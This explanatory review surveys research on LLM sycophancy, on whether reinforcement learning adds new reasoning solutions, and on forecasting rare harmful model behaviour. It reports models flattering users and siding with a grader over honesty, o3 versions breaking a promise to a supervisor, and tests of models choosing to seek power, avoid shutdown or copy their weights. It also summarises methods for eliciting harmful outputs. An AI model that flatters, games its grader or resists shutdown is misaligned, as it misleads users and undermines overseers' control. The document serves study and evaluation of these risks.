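Of the 3,027 human replies to the general questions, 2,988 came from Reddit and 39 from ten professional advice columnists. For nearly all the Reddit questions, the researchers used the reply with the most votes. An audience liked these replies, and they came from strangers who will never meet the person they are advising and lose nothing by being blunt. They may differ a lot from the average reply, and even more from what the average person would say face to face.

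The human baseline of zero for r/AmITheAsshole is even less like an average. Cheng and colleagues took the verdict from the top comment and kept only posts where it went against the poster, so a post's baseline would be zero even if 30% of commenters had sided with the poster. They report that their result also holds with other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers. This partly addresses the problem, but those workers are also strangers to the people they judge.

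People flatter and agree much more in some relationships than in others. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on human flattery, which has mostly studied unequal roles such as employee and supervisor, political adviser and politician, or salesperson and customer. It notes that an AI system usually provides a service, so users expect it to accommodate them. A model that approves of 87% of users' actions is clearly unlike a popular Reddit commenter but might be quite like a close friend or a hotel receptionist. Researchers could test this by asking friends, sales staff and customer-service workers to answer the same questions.

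Another objection, which *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) raises, is that models' moral judgements are known to differ from people's, so a gap between the two may reflect this disagreement instead of a tendency to please. A model that thought leaving rubbish in a park was acceptable would clear the person who left it, even if an angry park keeper asked the question.

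### Both sides of the same conflict

In a more direct test, a model reads about the same conflict twice, once from each side, and judges each time whether the speaker is at fault. A model that clears both speakers has probably changed its judgement to suit the user. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 such pairs from r/AmITheAsshole. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother then asks about the same evening. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both speakers in 25% of pairs. A very lenient model might also clear both, so the test does not rule out leniency as the explanation.

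The study compared four models in the consumer app and through the programming interface (API) that developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3 differed in the opposite direction, clearing both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app.

Klem and Peters also scored replies to 1,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had blamed. They scored the replies for emotional validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the poster's description of events. The table combines these three measures with the test of both sides.

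| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of this behaviour is ordinary tact, so a high rate is not always a fault, and the comparison between columns is more informative. Companies add instructions, safety filters and other features to their apps. Any of these could have caused the differences, but the study could not show which. The result fits the idea that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it receives, but a company may also give app users a slightly different model.

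A review cited in the study found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through APIs. Testing through an API would underestimate how often the public sees sycophantic replies from three of these four models.

### Whether people prefer agreement

If rewards cause sycophancy, people should rate affirming answers more highly. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of a Reddit post and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of affirming answers about 9% to 15% higher. In the two that compared AI replies directly, they were also about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

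In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They did not include a balanced chatbot, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but they don't show whether people prefer flattery to fair advice.

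*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a limit to this preference. In the study, 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. Others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, for which the gap was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less interested in using it again, although the evidence for this was weak.

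The two studies are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend over time. But people may want more support in a quarrel with their sister than in an investment decision, which is less personal.

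### Agreement in the rating data

Experiments on users do not show what is in developers' training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). It also labelled whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic.

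| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For example, when the user made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

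Their figures are more consistent with that account than this conclusion suggests. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the category closest to the Reddit conflicts, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose developers recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. The preference for misplaced agreement thus depends strongly on who rates the answers and how.

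Even a weak preference can matter after training. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% majority that preference training could turn into 98% in the earlier example. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this shows only that a small gap in the ratings does not guarantee a small effect. Training models on the three datasets would have measured the effect directly, but the researchers did not do this.

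The researchers ran a training experiment in which a model acted as the judge. They picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write a grading guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Llama model, some with guides that emphasised a value and others with guides that emphasised its opposite.

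After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations with the first kind of guide and 36.9% with the second. The gap was only three percentage points, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10. For another 20 randomly chosen values, the effect was positive for some and negative for others. Reward can therefore increase sycophancy by accident, but this experiment does not show how often it does so in commercial models.

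### Imitation of polite text

Models could also have learned to agree from their training text, which includes plenty of polite and supportive writing. This can explain their leniency on r/AmITheAsshole posts only if the chat format leads them to imitate writers such as counsellors, customer-service staff or earlier chatbots. If a model instead treated a post as the start of a Reddit thread, the most likely continuation would often be a blunt verdict.

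Some evidence suggests that models' sycophancy depends on the apparent situation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of a different person made little difference. Long conversations about someone's life raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user, while an equally long series of science and mathematics questions lowered it slightly. The rate was also higher with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34%) than with those who seemed open to it (14%). People probably adjust to their listeners in similar ways, but the study did not compare the models with people.

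Imitation alone does not easily explain how much the models differ. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, so differences in post-training are a more plausible cause of the range. Researchers could test this directly by giving a base model the same posts, once as a Reddit thread and once as a conversation with an assistant, then repeating the conversation version after each stage of post-training.

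### Agreement and praise are separate inside a model

Both explanations become harder to test if "sycophancy" covers several different behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of several open models. They used simple questions that the models could answer correctly when asked neutrally. Agreeing with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, for example, counted as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing that 18 − 12 = 6 counted as genuine agreement. Some replies also praised the user.

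For each behaviour, the team found a direction in activation space by averaging the activations for replies that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average for those that did not. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, are directions of the same kind. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 of the main model (about 0.07). The direction for praise was largely separate from both in every layer.

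The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations while it was answering. This changed the targeted behaviour strongly and the other two very little, including in models from different families. The models' activations distinguish true claims from false ones even when the replies agree with both, so sycophantic agreement is more than a general habit of repeating what a user says.

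The finding means that different kinds of sycophancy could have different causes. For example, polite text could account for much of the praise, and rewards for much of the false agreement. Training a model to stop praising users might not change how often it agrees with their mistakes. The finding does not show where the distinction came from, though, because the models had all gone through post-training and a base model might have similar directions.

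### Siding with the grader

In ordinary chat, pleasing the user and earning a high reward usually require the same answer, so it is hard to tell which aim training has reinforced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

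The team fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task by any means. The team then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

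| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended almost entirely on what the documents said about the grader. The team also ran 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or the developer. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. It is therefore unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any document.

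The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and all the versions came from a single training run. The tasks involved programming instead of personal advice, so the study does not show that the same process makes chatbots affirm their users. It does show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, even against its user's wishes. If the same happens in chat training, how often a model sides with users or criticises them would depend on whether its graders reward agreement or candour.

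## Correct solutions that are rare or that no human had found

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct, so developers can reward ability instead of agreement. A model trained this way can write predictably and still solve hard problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small Qwen base model on 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model used 3.2, typically "Alright, I have this problem". But 19.3% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 10.0% of the base model's.

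### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model can even become better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict written moves, using a collection of about a billion games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating and had no access to the rules or a view of the board.

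At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450. A player rated 1,450 would normally take about 93% of the points against someone rated 1,000. The model trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The low temperature was essential. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned perfectly plays each move as often as the players do, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's.

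Suppose three players face positions with ten legal moves, one of which is best. Each player knows the best move in a different third of the positions and picks at random in the rest, so each finds it 40% of the time. In any one position, the player who knows the best move always plays it, and the other two each play it a tenth of the time. The best move therefore makes up 40% of the training moves for that position, while each of the other nine makes up less than 7%. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on these moves plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player does. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the best move because it picks the most common one.

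This works like a vote, and it fails when voters make the same mistake. If, in every position, the two players who don't know it both choose the same tempting but wrong capture, that capture makes up two-thirds of the training moves. The model would then always play the capture and never the best move, although each player finds the best move in a third of the positions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the third model had too few varied mistakes to learn from. In common positions, the players in its training data varied their moves less than those in the two weaker groups. That fits the theory, but three models are too few to confirm it.

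Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with simulated experts and invented facts. Each of the 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues note, but a model can still do well if people who know a subject write about it more than others do. It can also combine knowledge from different sources. If one text names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, a model may be able to identify where the company's founder was born, even if neither writer could.

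The low spread that makes stories repetitive therefore made these chess models stronger. The most common answer in the data can be better than what any single person would reliably give. However, *Transcendence* stresses that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, since it selects moves that people already play.

### Measuring rare successes

To find out whether a model can produce a rare correct solution, researchers let it try many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

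pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Researchers average pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, over a set of problems. At k = 1, this average is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it measures coverage, which is the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

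A model can be better on one of these and worse on the other. In the table below, an imaginary base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 60% |

### The argument that RLVR adds no new solutions

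Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and image-based problems gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

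The team inferred that RLVR makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and adding a KL penalty lowered pass@128 considerably. But a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model, even at large k.

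Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why RLVR has difficulty with the hardest problems. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

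If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail 92% of the time.

Training on other problems changes the same weights, so a rare solution can disappear with nothing to restore it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper on this loss, tested a method that helps a model stay able to solve problems the base model can sometimes solve. Most of the method's advantage came from preventing the loss of that ability.

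### Lucky guesses

In mathematics, pass@k usually counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A base model that could rule out most of the numbers would need far fewer guesses to have the same chance.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They retested one of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model now stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, because the base model soon found correctly reasoned solutions, and the trained model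 showed no improvement on Minerva.

A language model with eight billion parameters judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems. Yue and colleagues had themselves read solutions to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and five of six in AIME 2024. Base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' scores on AIME, but they do not explain the whole pattern.

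### Problems that a model had never solved

A more direct test is whether training lets a model solve problems it previously failed at every attempt. Two small studies found little sign that it does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model from before training solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had missed.

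Longer training may do better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning. ProRL uses many more training steps and a wider range of tasks, and its developers report new abilities. *What Broke & Why* leaves open whether ProRL would have worked.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, both in the kind of mathematics used for training and on a separate test. As training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, which offset these gains. Some of the gains may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model might have solved some of these problems in a second round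 of attempts.

A model can also find new solutions by getting better at steps it can already do. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four algebra-like systems, one of which adds distances written in base 7 with letters for digits. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, they now solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems.

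The reason is that the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a problem needs five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds 17% of the time. The effect grows with the number of steps. In a 100-step proof, improving from 90% to 99% per step would raise the chance of success from about one in 38,000 to 37%.

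The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new solution. The long solution always had some probability, so Yue and colleagues could say that training only made it more likely. But a solution that nobody could have found in any practical number of attempts is new for most purposes. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

Rewarding partial solutions can help a model learn to solve problems on which all its attempts fail. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on a family of programming puzzles in a language they had invented. A small post-trained Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary RLVR did not help. The team then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for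 about 450 steps after the switch, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In a separate test on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder problems and new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

A stronger model can also help training get started. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Average pass@256 across five starting models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

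*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. RLVR mostly relies on features that the base model already has, so it improves easy problems much more than hard ones. A model can also learn to solve hard problems, but it tends to forget easy ones as it does. In heavily trained subjects this forgetting hides the gain, but in others pass@k can rise.

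Overall, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion about the standard RLVR they tested, but not as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### Open problems solved in 2026

All these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, larger systems solved problems that mathematicians had not. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite, and a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who found the method and does not concern whether the proof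 is correct.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the groups as families of related results and reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

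A model limited to the average ability, or even the best ability, of the people it learned from could not have produced these results. The vote that strengthened the chess models does not fully explain them, because it can only pick out answers that people already give. Combining known methods, carrying out long arguments more reliably and making many attempts could all have contributed. Outside researchers cannot measure how much each contributed, or compare the October model's pass@k with its base model's, because OpenAI has not released the model.

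### One solution or many approaches

Solving an open problem takes only one correct solution, so these successes do not show that models cover the range of approaches people would try. pass@k does not measure that range either, because a model that finds 100 different proofs of a theorem gets the same score as one that finds the same proof 100 times.

A second proof of a theorem can be valuable if it also works for a related problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model more reliable at producing correct solutions it could already find, while it loses other correct solutions. In some models, word choice became less predictable on average while the final answers became more alike. Olmo 3 also lost variety among its correct answers on several tasks. None of these studies compared a model's solutions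 with human ones, so we do not know which human approaches the models miss.

A wider range of approaches can also improve accuracy. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned some models on problems solved by reasoning forwards, some on problems solved by reasoning backwards, and some on both. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had learned both methods did better because reinforcement learning could select the one that suited each type of problem. Models that had learned only one method did not develop a new one during reinforcement learning.

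A model can gain most of the accuracy that RLVR provides without losing as much variety as RLVR usually removes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but replaced its next token with the RLVR-trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy, which suggests that most of the benefit of RLVR comes from a small number of token choices. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The method requires more computation because both models have to run at every step.

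## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

With enough attempts, a model can find a correct solution that it rarely produces. The same is true of rare failures, and people send a popular model millions of messages. A model that usually gives ordinary answers will therefore still behave badly in some conversations.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to one user message in a million. A test of 1,000 messages has a 99.9% chance of missing this behaviour. If users send 100 million messages, about 100 of the responses will be harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, for this reason, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

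### What a clean test can rule out

If a behaviour occurs at a rate of p per query, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a test of n queries finds no cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

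A test of 1,000 queries with no cases is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 cases in 100 million queries. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million queries with no cases.

Some worrying behaviour is common enough to count directly, given enough data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user, such as by distorting their view of reality. Severe cases of each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper estimates that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is about one in 1,300, so a test of 1,000 conversations would include no such case nearly half the time.

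### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by looking at each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the behaviour each time it answers that query. This probability shows how likely the behaviour was even when a single answer does not contain it.

Even when a model's most likely answer to a harmful request is a refusal, there is often some chance that it will comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five post-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose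 from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare errors by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

A few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one has a probability of 10%. If the model answers each query once, that one query accounts for about 99% of the expected failures. But small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

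### Extending the trend to a larger deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many future queries using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. They assume the Gumbel shape, in which each equal step up the scale cuts the share of queries above it by about the same factor.

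The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score above each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
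5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, read the score from the line and convert it back to a probability.

The table gives an invented example. For simplicity, it draws the line through two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries above this level | Elicitation probability | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
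| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 5.18 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 | −1.36 |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount, which multiplies −ln p by 0.75. So if no query in a test had more than about a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce it about 2% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

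Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. One was giving information about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The other was choosing, in multiple-choice questions, a misaligned action such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For the second kind, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) instead of the user's message.

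In most tests, the team forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. It compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
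| Dangerous information: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one case (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The bell curve does worse because it depends mostly on typical queries, and a model's behaviour on those is a poor guide to its behaviour on the most extreme ones.

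An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the team reports that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In absolute terms, the errors were below two percentage points because the probabilities were tiny.

The probabilities were tiny partly because the team usually measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in the highest probability in that test was 0.17 powers of ten.

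### When the forecast fails

The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. In these experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. But real users find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it change their approach when one fails. A forecast also holds only for the version of the model that researchers tested, because further training can change its behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on other tasks.

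Even small changes in a request's wording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that this often happened when they had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. In one case, the riskiest rewording raised the chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

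A test must also be large enough to reach the extreme tail. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual and very risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries and will probably be too low. It will also be too low if the tail curves upwards beyond the test data.

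Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the result for the next 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

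Jones and colleagues found underestimates only 34% of the time. Their artificial queries were probably more alike than real messages are, which would make a small sample more representative. But the two studies used different models and behaviours, so this explanation is uncertain.

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the models instead of the forecasting method, fine-tuning them so that their highest risk scores would follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and made the worst cases less severe. Post-training can therefore change the shape of a model's tail, though the largest model they trained had eight billion parameters.

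### Searching for rare behaviour

Researchers can also search for failures directly. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training one model to write inputs that make another produce a chosen behaviour, and reports success rates above 80%. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search may find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

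Importance sampling searches for rare answers while keeping track of their probabilities. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it less safe, then sampled answers from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the altered model and one in 100,000 in the original, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. Fifty appearances in 500 samples then give an estimate of one in 100,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

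Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, did better still on one small model by blending its predictions with those of a less safe version. They measured how the failure rate fell as the blend moved towards the original model, then extended that trend to estimate the original model's own rate.

Both methods estimate how often a given query produces a rare answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how rare the queries that trigger severe behaviour are. They raise the threshold for severity in stages, each time generating new queries near those that passed the previous threshold. If 10% pass at each of five stages, the overall rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers. However, it builds queries from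 randomly chosen tokens, so its rates are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write one instead. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast for the new model. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

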